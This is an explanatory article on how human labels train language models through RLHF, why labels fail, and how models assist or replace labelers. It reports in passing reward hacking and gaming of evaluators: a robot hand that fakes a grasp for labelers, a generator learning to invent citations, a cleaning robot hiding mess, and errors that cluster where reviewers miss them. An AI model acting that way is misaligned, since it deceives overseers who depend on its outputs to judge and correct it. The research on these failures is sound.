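# How language models help human labelers, and how far they can replace them

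## How human labels train a language model, and why labelers need help

Human labels are people's judgements about a language model's outputs, for instance that one of two answers is better than the other. Developers use them to train models and to measure how good the models are. A large language model first learns only to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions or tell the truth, and labels are one of the main ways to instill that tendency. Most labelers, also called raters or annotators, are paid contractors.

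Labeling gets harder as models improve. Almost anyone can tell that a chatbot ignored the question, but few people can tell whether two hundred lines of plausible code contain a security hole. Developers have responded by using models to help labelers. A model may draft an answer for the labeler to correct, describe the flaws it finds in an answer, look up evidence, or do the judging while people write the rules and audit the results. The problems this help must fix depend on how training uses labels and how labels go wrong.

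### What labelers do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how people labeled data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For about 13,000 prompts in the training data, a labeler wrote a demonstration, an answer that showed the model what to do. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked several model outputs from best to worst. In evaluations, they also rated single outputs from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as made-up facts or harmful advice.

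Some labels carry more information than others. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, which a model has translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A labeler could score this translation 0.7, mark "worst" as a major error and "are" as a minor one, or correct both words. The score is the quickest to use but loses the most information. It is also hard to give, because people struggle to reduce a complex output to one number. Comparisons, which record only which of two or more outputs is better, tend to be easier to collect, and the training method described next uses them.

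### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator, which is the model in training, produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine outputs at a time because one ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four outputs to 36 for nine.

The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. The scores have to predict the labelers' choices, and the link between the two is a standard formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of outputs A and B, then

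P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. When A scores 1 point more than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over all comparisons small.

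In the last step, the generator answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the generator became very different from its original version, because optimizing too strongly for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved generator's answers and repeat the cycle.

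Training on human labels worked well. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the reward model only learns to predict what labelers approve of. It predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group 70% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so it predicted a labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have. If labelers approve of a bad output, a good reward model will give it a high score too.

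### Why labels fail on hard tasks

Some labeling errors have ordinary causes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that labelers often earn a fixed amount per example, which encourages them to rush, and that their attention fades. Better pay and checks would help, but only partly, because people miss errors even when they have plenty of time. The paper cites an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

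Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem either. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave code to contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They still missed many bugs that models caught. After reading the reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the missed bugs mostly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs.

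In one of their examples, a model was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its solution checked whether the file's full path starts with those characters, which looks right. But the path of a neighbouring directory called "/safedir2" also starts with them, so an attacker could use a directory with a name like that to get around the check. A labeler who tests the function only on a few ordinary files won't find the flaw.

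In other cases the labeler doesn't see the information needed to judge the output. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained, with RLHF, to grasp an object. The labelers watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, so they couldn't tell whether the hand was holding the object or was only in front of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

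Fact-checking, a common labeling task, gives a sense of how often labelers make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), 475 people who could search the web judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time.

### Random and systematic errors

A reward model can learn which answer is better even when one label in four is wrong. Suppose careful labelers would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but careless labelers flip a fifth of all labels at random. A still wins 74% of the comparisons. The reward model learns a gap of about 1.0 between the two scores instead of 2.2, but it scores A higher, and more labels make that ranking more reliable.

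Experiments support this up to a point. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of the labels with random ones, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced and 0.757 with half replaced. It fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when every label was random. The losses were larger on reasoning and on difficult conversations, where labelers also err most. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), however, argues that reward models memorise labeling errors and that training then amplifies them. It estimates that 39% of the labels in one well-known public dataset of human preferences are noisy, though some of those presumably reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

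Collecting more labels does not fix systematic errors. Suppose answer B contains an invented citation, and the citation impresses labelers enough that they prefer B six times in ten. The reward model will score B higher by about 0.4. Ten times as many labels will only make this estimate more precise, and the generator will learn to invent citations. Labelers have many such biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistent judgements about harm lean toward permissiveness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a labeler's state during a session,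 such as tiredness, also push the labels in a consistent direction.

The fact-checking data suggest that labelers often make mistakes on the same items. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 usable ratings per sentence, and using the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If each labeler had erred independently, and equally often on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The errors evidently clustered on certain sentences, though mistakes in the reference labels, which also came from people, could account for some of this. Hiring more labelers therefore improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent.

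When labelers have different biases, a reasonable statistical correction is to give each labeler a separate set of parameters in the reward model, so that a labeler who always favours long answers has less influence on how the model scores length. This doesn't work for a bias that all the labelers share, because the comparisons contain nothing to correct it against. Somebody has to know the right answer by other means.

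Not every systematic error does damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews training in which automatic checkers replace labelers, and concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the generator cannot exploit them to gain reward. In one case, leaky programming tests inflated the reward during training, but accuracy on fresh problems did not change, and the share of solutions wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. Errors are dangerous when a recognisable kind of output, such as a long or confident answer, reliably causes labelers to make them and the generator can learn to produce that output.

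Training also changes which errors remain, because the generator learns to avoid the flaws that labelers catch but not the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation leaves their mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A labeler's accuracy on an untrained model's outputs can therefore overstate how accurate the labeler will be later in training.

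### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of ensuring safe behaviour with only limited access to the true objective, because evaluating it takes too many resources to do often. In their example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot want a result that would please the user after a few hours of close inspection. The user could judge the work this way but doesn't have hours to spend on each training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

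By 2022, the worry had become labelers' competence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may surpass people in most of the skills a task requires. Supervision here means providing labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach human level. Lack of competence is the harder problem, because even a patient labeler cannot check a proof in a field they do not know.

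Google DeepMind's safety team prefers the name "amplified oversight" for work on the second problem. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, say they aim to supervise any single situation almost as well as a person who fully understood why the system produced its output. They avoid the word "scalable" because it can suggest covering a large number of situations. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats covering many situations as a separate problem and assigns it to cheaper AI judges, while conceding that these will be less accurate than the expensive oversight.

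### Using models to judge models

Two papers from 2018 proposed similar solutions, in which people train a model on a helping task they can judge, then use its help to judge something harder.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, which one person can neither do nor understand well enough to judge. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model then trains on the team's answers. As the model improves, so do the team's answers, which provide better training data. The experiments used five toy computing problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. This shows that the process can work without going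 wrong, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it is not evidence about people and messy real tasks.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a method closer to ordinary labeling. A first model is trained from unaided human feedback and helps people evaluate the outputs of a second, the second helps with a third, and so on. In their example, a model writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every label would be too slow, so other models summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the labeler uses this information to judge the novel. Each helper has a narrower task than the novel-writing model, and people can train it with ordinary RLHF.

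Leike and colleagues base this on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They argue by analogy with computer science, where finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. They note that a bare yes or no is an exception, since it is as hard to check as to produce, but asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier again.

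For assistance to work, judging the help must be easier than judging the task itself, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They give the example that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A programmer who would never have noticed the "/safedir" flaw can confirm it in a minute once a model has pointed it out.

Labelers can probably check the problems a helper points out much more easily than they can notice what it leaves out. A labeler can check a reported spelling mistake at a glance, but may have to read a whole book to know whether a plot summary has skipped over a contradiction in the thirtieth chapter. When McAleese and colleagues considered how to train models to criticise code, they noted that contractors may struggle to verify a critique's obscure claims and may fail to notice an important problem that it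 omits. Leike and colleagues also warned that if all the helpers neglect the same aspect of a task, the next model can optimise that aspect in any direction. They left open whether a helper's small mistakes grow into larger ones in the model it helps to train, or whether the process can be set up to reduce them. Researchers have also proposed checking the help itself, for instance by breaking it into smaller claims or having two models debate it before a human judge.

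## The range from human to machine feedback

To produce a label, people or models have to write the candidate answers, find evidence about them, find their flaws and give a verdict. They also have to write the rules for what counts as a good answer, and they should audit the finished labels. Models can take over each of these jobs separately, so saying only that people or models labeled a dataset leaves out most of what matters about its quality.

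Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar split in engineering, dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. They warned that automating a function changes the work left to people as well as reducing it. A labeler who checks a model's verdicts, for example, has a different job from one who forms their own.

### Six ways to divide the work

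The table lists six common arrangements, in rough order of how much models do.

| Arrangement | Who drafts the answers | Who looks for evidence and flaws | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All-human labeling | People | People | People |
| 2. Model drafts | Models | People | People |
| 3. Assisted judging | Models | Models, then people | People |
| 4. Verdict review | Models | Models, then people | A model proposes, people confirm or overrule |
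| 5. Routing | Models | Whoever judges the item | Models for most items, people for uncertain ones |
| 6. Model judging | Models | Models | Models, under rules that people write; people audit a sample |

An example from McAleese and colleagues illustrates how arrangements of human and machine feedback differ. The function is meant to accept only files in "/safedir", but its path check also accepts files from "/safedir2", so a good label would mark it as insecure.

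In all-human labeling, a programmer sees only the task and writes the function as a demonstration. The programmer could easily write the faulty check. If nobody notices the error, the model learns from the function as an example of good work.

When a model writes the drafts, the labeler ranks two or more finished functions, as in ordinary RLHF. Suppose one draft has the faulty check in tidy, well-commented code and the other has a safe check in clumsy code. Both work on ordinary files, so a labeler who tests them only on such files will probably prefer the tidy one. If both drafts have the faulty check, the labeler cannot report it by ranking them.

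In assisted judging, the labeler also sees evidence or a critique. OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, wrote that the check was insecure because an attacker could use a similarly named directory or a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to a file stored elsewhere. It recommended a Python function called commonpath "or a more robust method". With this critique, the labeler can reject the function being judged. But commonpath fixes only the directory problem. It compares whole directory names, so it rejects "/safedir2". It doesn't follow links, so a link inside "/safedir" could still lead to a password file. A labeler who trusted the recommendation of commonpath would approve a repaired function that is still insecure.

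In verdict review, the labeler sees the function with a model's verdict, such as "correct, 6 out of 7". If the model missed the hole, the labeler expects the code to be fine, runs a few tests that pass, and confirms the verdict. The dataset then records that a person approved the function.

Routing means deciding item by item whether to use a model's judgement or a person's, usually according to how confident the model is. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. The model's verdict stood when its confidence was above 0.62, and people judged the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. If 45 of 50 runs approved the file function, the confidence would be 0.9 and no person would check it, but if only 28 did, the confidence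 would be 0.56 and a labeler would judge the function. Routing therefore fails when the model is confident and wrong, or when the labeler who gets an uncertain item misses the flaw.

In model judging, people write the rules and see only a sample of the results. Constitutional AI and RLAIF train models on comparisons made this way. The rules may be general principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rubric for a prompt asking for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. It requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. For the file function, a model applying the rule "the code checks the path before opening the file" would miss the hole every time. A rule that mentioned links and similarly named directories would catch it, but its author would have to know about the problem beforehand.

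An audit can miss a rare flaw. If one approved program in 200 has this hole, a random audit of 100 programs has a 39% chance of including at least one, and the auditor still has to recognise it. Audits are usually small because they take time. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) used models to judge whether Luxembourgish sentences had correct labels for names and dates, in order to build a dataset of nearly 29,000 sentences. Two native speakers checked 500 sentences, which took each six hours. They disagreed on 86 and settled those by discussion. The researchers then used the agreed labels to choose the best model judge.

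### Two quantities behind one slider

These arrangements are sometimes placed on a range from human to machine. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) does this for judging whether documents are relevant to a search, with a range that runs from human judgement through AI assistance and human verification to full automation. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) attached percentages to a similar range, and rated the case in which a person verifies a model's first-pass judgement as 30% human and 60% machine. These percentages add up to only 90%, and it is hard to say what they measure, since the person makes the final decision on every label.

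A single number for where feedback falls between human and machine has to combine the share of labels that models give with no person involved and how much of a "human" label's content comes from a model.

Take 1,000 functions. In verdict review, a labeler might sign all 1,000 labels but examine only 50 functions closely enough to reach a verdict of their own. In routing, models might settle 850 and leave 150 to people who don't see the models' verdicts. On paper, the reviewed dataset is entirely human-labeled and the routed one only 15%, yet the routed dataset contains three times as many independent human judgements. In general, if models give a share s of the labels, and people simply adopt the model's verdict in a share c of the rest, the independent share is

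(1 − s) × (1 − c)

This is 0.05 for the reviewed dataset and 0.15 for the routed one.

The figure of 50 is invented, but people do often adopt suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. Workers who saw GPT-4's tags chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. If the workers who saw suggestions kept every proposed tag they would have chosen unaided, they also accepted roughly 70–80% of the ones they would otherwise have left out.

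These tasks are subjective, so some of the extra tags may have been reasonable and simply overlooked by people. Experts may also defer less than crowdworkers do. Even so, the suggestions changed the results. Unaided workers tagged 4 quotes with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw suggestions tagged 19. Schroeder and colleagues also measured GPT-4's average F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous tags and has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they graded GPT-4 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

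Agreement between labelers also becomes less informative when they see a model's suggestions. All five workers chose the same proposed tag 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. Much of the agreement in the second case came from workers seeing the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence than usual that a label is reliable.

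Model content can enter human labels in less obvious ways. When McAleese and colleagues tested teams of contractors and model critics, they filled in the contractor's review with the critic's comments and let the contractor edit it. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The deletions reflected human judgement, but the finished reviews still contained a lot of the critic's text. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected comparisons for training reward models, the guideline for human annotators included passages about using language models. The researchers removed those passages when they gave the guideline to model judges. Rules can also come from models. Lambert describes prompts that instruct a model to write the rubric for each task.

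Designing a method to divide work between a model and a person doesn't guarantee how much the person will contribute. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a method in which a model splits a question into parts, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing the model's verdicts instead of sharing the work.

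Hiding the model's answers from annotators avoids this problem. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) used three models to judge whether company reports followed international accounting standards. The models agreed on 11,161 of 20,000 items (56%), and the researchers set these aside for training with the models' labels and no human review. They prioritized the other 8,839 for human labeling, and the annotators could not see the models' answers. The unanimous items are the weak point, because models can agree on a mistake. Faggioli and colleagues warned that models trained on similar web text may give highly correlated judgements.

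People can keep a lot of control over labeling even when a model produces a large share of the labels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticised a widely used ten-level scale from 1978 for implying that more automation must mean less human control, and proposed treating the two as separate dimensions. People who write precise labeling rules and audit carefully may influence a dataset more than people who approve a long queue of a model's labels.

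### Self-correction and automatic grading

Self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then improves it, resembles assisted labeling. If a model found and repaired the security hole in its file function, the user would get safer code, but the developer would have no new judgement of whether the code is safe. McAleese and colleagues therefore distinguish self-correction from scalable oversight. They add that it has worked more clearly when the model receives extra information while correcting, such as a test result.

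In automatic grading, a model scores other models' answers so that developers can compare them. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, uses a model to check the answers. On 150 of them, every judge model the researchers tried matched human verdicts more than 96% of the time. One of the more expensive judges, Claude Opus 4.7, cost about 0.4 cents per question. Errors matter less here than in training. A grader that overlooks the "/safedir2" problem gives some models too high a score, but the models don't train on that score, so they don't learn to exploit the oversight. The risk returns if developers use the same grader as a source of reward, or repeatedly pick whichever version of a model scores best on it.

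### Cost, speed and responsibility

Model labels have become much cheaper relative to human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. The model's price included judging each pair twice, once in each order, because models can favour an answer for its position. For 2026, Lambert puts a human comparison at about $1 to more than $10 and a model's at less than $0.01. Human labels cost more for hard tasks. McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically spent fifty minutes on a code review, which would cost $25 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

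If a human label costs $5 and a model label costs one cent, having people judge 1,000 items costs $5,000. Having a model judge them all and routing 15% to people costs $760, while auditing only 2% costs $110. The savings from routing are realistic. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes routing as the dominant way of combining people and models in annotation, and cites earlier work that cut costs by 50–96%.

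Having people review a model's verdicts saves money only if it makes them faster, and it may not. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the difference came from answering an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Replacing the person does save time. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model judged summaries of customer-service cases about 15 times faster than human annotators and matched an expert's labels better than they did on almost every measure.

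Human and model feedback differ in their errors as well as in price and speed. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while model comparisons have low noise and high bias. "Low bias" seems generous to human labelers, who share many biases. But if a developer uses one model to judge everything, that model's mistakes will mostly be systematic.

Responsibility for a label also becomes less clear as models do more of the judging. When people judge unaided, a developer can ask the labeler to explain. The accounting project made this easier by recording a short written reason and the time spent on each human label, and two senior annotators settled difficult cases. In verdict review, a labeler is nominally responsible but may have done little more than agree with the model. When routing leaves items to models, no person has judged them, so whoever chose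 the confidence threshold is responsible. In model judging, the people who wrote the rules and decided how much to audit are responsible. They can correct mistakes more easily than a manager of human labelers can. If they discover that a rule ignores symbolic links, they can rewrite it and have the model judge every function again at little cost.

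## Models that draft candidates and first-pass labels

Models can draft several answers for a labeler to compare, one answer for the labeler to edit, the label itself, or the prompts and test questions that the labels will be about. A draft saves people from starting with nothing, but it also influences their judgement.

### Sampling several answers

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so running it several times on the same prompt gives different answers. The labeler only has to decide which are better. Developers can fit a reward model to these choices or train the generator directly on the answers that people rated highest. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on the highest-rated answers and on human demonstrations. Fernandes and colleagues point out that training only on the best answers discards what the model could learn from the others. It also requires at least one good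 answer, whereas a ranking of four bad answers still shows which faults are worse.

Sampling makes a good answer more likely to appear. If each draft is good with probability 0.3 and the drafts are independent, all four are bad with probability 0.7^4, or 0.24. The chance of at least one good draft is then

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76

But drafts from one model share its gaps in knowledge. A model that doesn't know about symbolic links will probably leave the same hole in all four versions of a file function. The 0.3 figure is also an average over easy and hard prompts. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest. The average is still 0.3, but four drafts include a good one only 49% of the time. Models that give labels can also share gaps in knowledge. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system that takes a majority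 vote among one model and up to two people, because a second or third model would often repeat the first one's label.

The labeler also has to recognise the good draft. Suppose 30% of drafts are good, 60% are obviously bad, and 10% are bad but look better to the labeler than any good draft. The labeler picks a good one only if the n drafts include a good one and no deceptive one. With independent drafts, this has probability

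0.9^n − 0.6^n

The value rises from 0.30 with one draft to 0.53 with four, then falls to 0.38 with nine and about 0.19 with sixteen. Beyond a certain number, extra drafts mostly give the labeler more chances to be fooled.

### Editing a draft

When people edit a single draft, they decide what to change and when the result is good enough to use. Developers have used such corrections to train translation models and separate models that correct translations automatically.

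People may be better at trimming a draft than at adding what it lacks. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics in interviews about India's AI policy. Two experts started from scratch and agreed on 27 topics. The other two started with 22 topics from GPT-4, mostly merged or deleted them, and finished with 12. All four then settled on a list of 20, five of which GPT-4 had missed completely. One of the five, civil society advocacy, was a substantial topic, with 16% coverage in these interviews. With only two experts on each side, personal habits may explain some of the difference. But McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who edited model-written critiques, also deleted more readily than they added.

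### Pre-filled labels and anchoring

When a model fills in a label first, the labeler decides whether to accept or correct it. The main danger is anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a value they have already seen. Anchoring overlaps with automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of that bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

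Anchoring affects trained annotators too. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied five students who had spent months labeling the grammar of English sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student labeled the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. Reviewers didn't know where the labels came from. They had to delete a # sign beside each word to approve its labels, a step meant to prevent passive approval. The fifth student acted as judge where the three versions disagreed. Judges preferred the version that began with a person 57–64% of the time, and 74–85% of the time when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one of the parsers made.

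Choi and colleagues found a similar effect with a language model. In a second stage, their experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Experts agreed with 44% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 71% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4 also found 58% of the labels that unaided experts chose and 80% of those that assisted experts chose. The suggestions more than doubled the experts' speed, from 96 to 225 words a minute.

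The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues was much larger, with 410 crowdworkers and a plan registered in advance. Workers adopted most of the suggested tags but didn't get faster, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how many they adopted. Workers with suggestions felt more confident but failed about as many questions testing basic understanding as workers without them, so a labeler's confidence is weak evidence that a suggestion helped.

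It is hard to say when pre-filling labels saves time. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that a model-assisted workflow took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 hours for manual annotation. Pre-filling presumably saves the most time when checking a label takes much less work than choosing one. But people also get faster when they stop reading carefully, so speed figures alone can't show whether the work became easier or the labelers became less careful.

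The effect on accuracy depends on which errors people notice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have made alone. It suggests reviewers mostly catch errors they can see by comparing a label with the page.

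A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. When people had to enter the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones, and accuracy barely changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

Reviewing can even make labels worse. Suppose a model is right with probability m, and reviewers fix a share f of its wrong labels but spoil a share s of its correct ones. The final accuracy is

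m(1 − s) + (1 − m)f

Review improves on the model's accuracy, m, only if (1 − m)f is greater than ms, where f is the share of the model's errors that reviewers fix and s is the share of its correct labels that they spoil. For a model that is right 90% of the time, reviewers who fix 77% of its errors improve the labels only if they spoil fewer than 8.6% of the correct ones. If they fix 31%, the limit is 3.4%. For a given f, the limit falls as models improve, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to spoil.

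### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Anchoring makes a model look better when developers test it against labels it drafted. Schroeder and colleagues found this effect with both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it supplied the suggestions.

Making reference labels by editing a model's output can also change which model looks best. Berzak and colleagues' two parsers were about equally accurate against labels that a person had drafted, at 82.3% and 82.1%. But each parser did better than the other against labels made by editing its own output. The first led by 89.2% to 84.9% on labels edited from its output, and the second led by 87.9% to 84.4% on labels edited from its own.

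Drafting with a different model only partly solves this problem. Both parsers scored higher against labels drafted by the other parser than against labels drafted by a person, because the two parsers shared some mistakes or conventions. Similarly, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against labels people made without help.

Checks have the same weakness when the reviewer can see the model's label. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, a researcher upheld 97 of the 102 model labels that could be decided. The paper acknowledges that the researcher was verifying labels, not relabeling blind. The true error rate may be higher than 5 in 102, since anchoring makes a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong label.

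A reference label can favour a model even if the model never suggested it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays over two sessions, one with help from an image classifier that was right 70% of the time and one without. Measured against labels from the public collection on which the researchers had trained the classifier, students' accuracy was 60.4% without help and 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then relabeled the images and classed 23 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the indeterminate images, where the classifier drew students towards the collection's labels. The panel members often disagreed, so their labels aren't necessarily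 better, but the size of the benefit clearly depended on whose labels counted as correct.

### Judging before seeing the draft

An obvious remedy is to show the model's label only after the labeler has recorded a judgement. Baltay and colleagues did this in the assisted session, so they could count the answers that changed. Judged by the collection's labels, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right after seeing the classifier's answer, and 59 from right to wrong. Judged by the panel's labels, on the 27 clear images, the counts were 61 and 40. The students' first answers were about as accurate as their answers in the unassisted session, so expecting help apparently didn't make them try less hard.

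*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, used the same order to avoid anchoring. The model still helped by catching clues that annotators had overlooked, such as the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian.

When people label an item before seeing the model's answer, developers get an independent label they can use to test the model. This order saves no labeling time, because the person does the whole task without help. People can also still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's. Baltay and colleagues had no group that saw the classifier's answer first, so their experiment can't show how much this order reduces anchoring.

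A less laborious option is to have people label a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions, use that sample to evaluate the model, and show them suggestions for everything else. Researchers don't always do this. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators tried labeling short texts both without suggestions and by correcting the model's labels, then used only correction for another 160. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing labelers the model's confidence or alternative labels, and other researchers have tried giving them several candidate answers with reasons for each.

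### Prompts and test questions

Models also write test questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic chose the behaviours to test themselves, such as flattering the user, and used language models to generate 154 sets of questions about them. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

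Generated prompts have since become routine in training. Lambert describes models that write new prompts from a few examples, revise existing prompts and filter the answers. Stanford's Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts in 2023, while later datasets such as Tülu 3 have around a million, far more than people could write carefully. Lambert says benchmarks and their correct answers still require human work. People have to decide what a test should measure, whether each question measures it, and what the right answer is. If they only delete bad questions from a model's list, they may miss whole subjects that the model left out, as the experts who started with GPT-4's topics did.

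### When labelers use models without saying so

Some crowd workers use a language model for tasks that researchers pay them to do themselves. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They recorded the workers' keystrokes and trained a detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones from an earlier study. The detector classed 33–46% of the 46 summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

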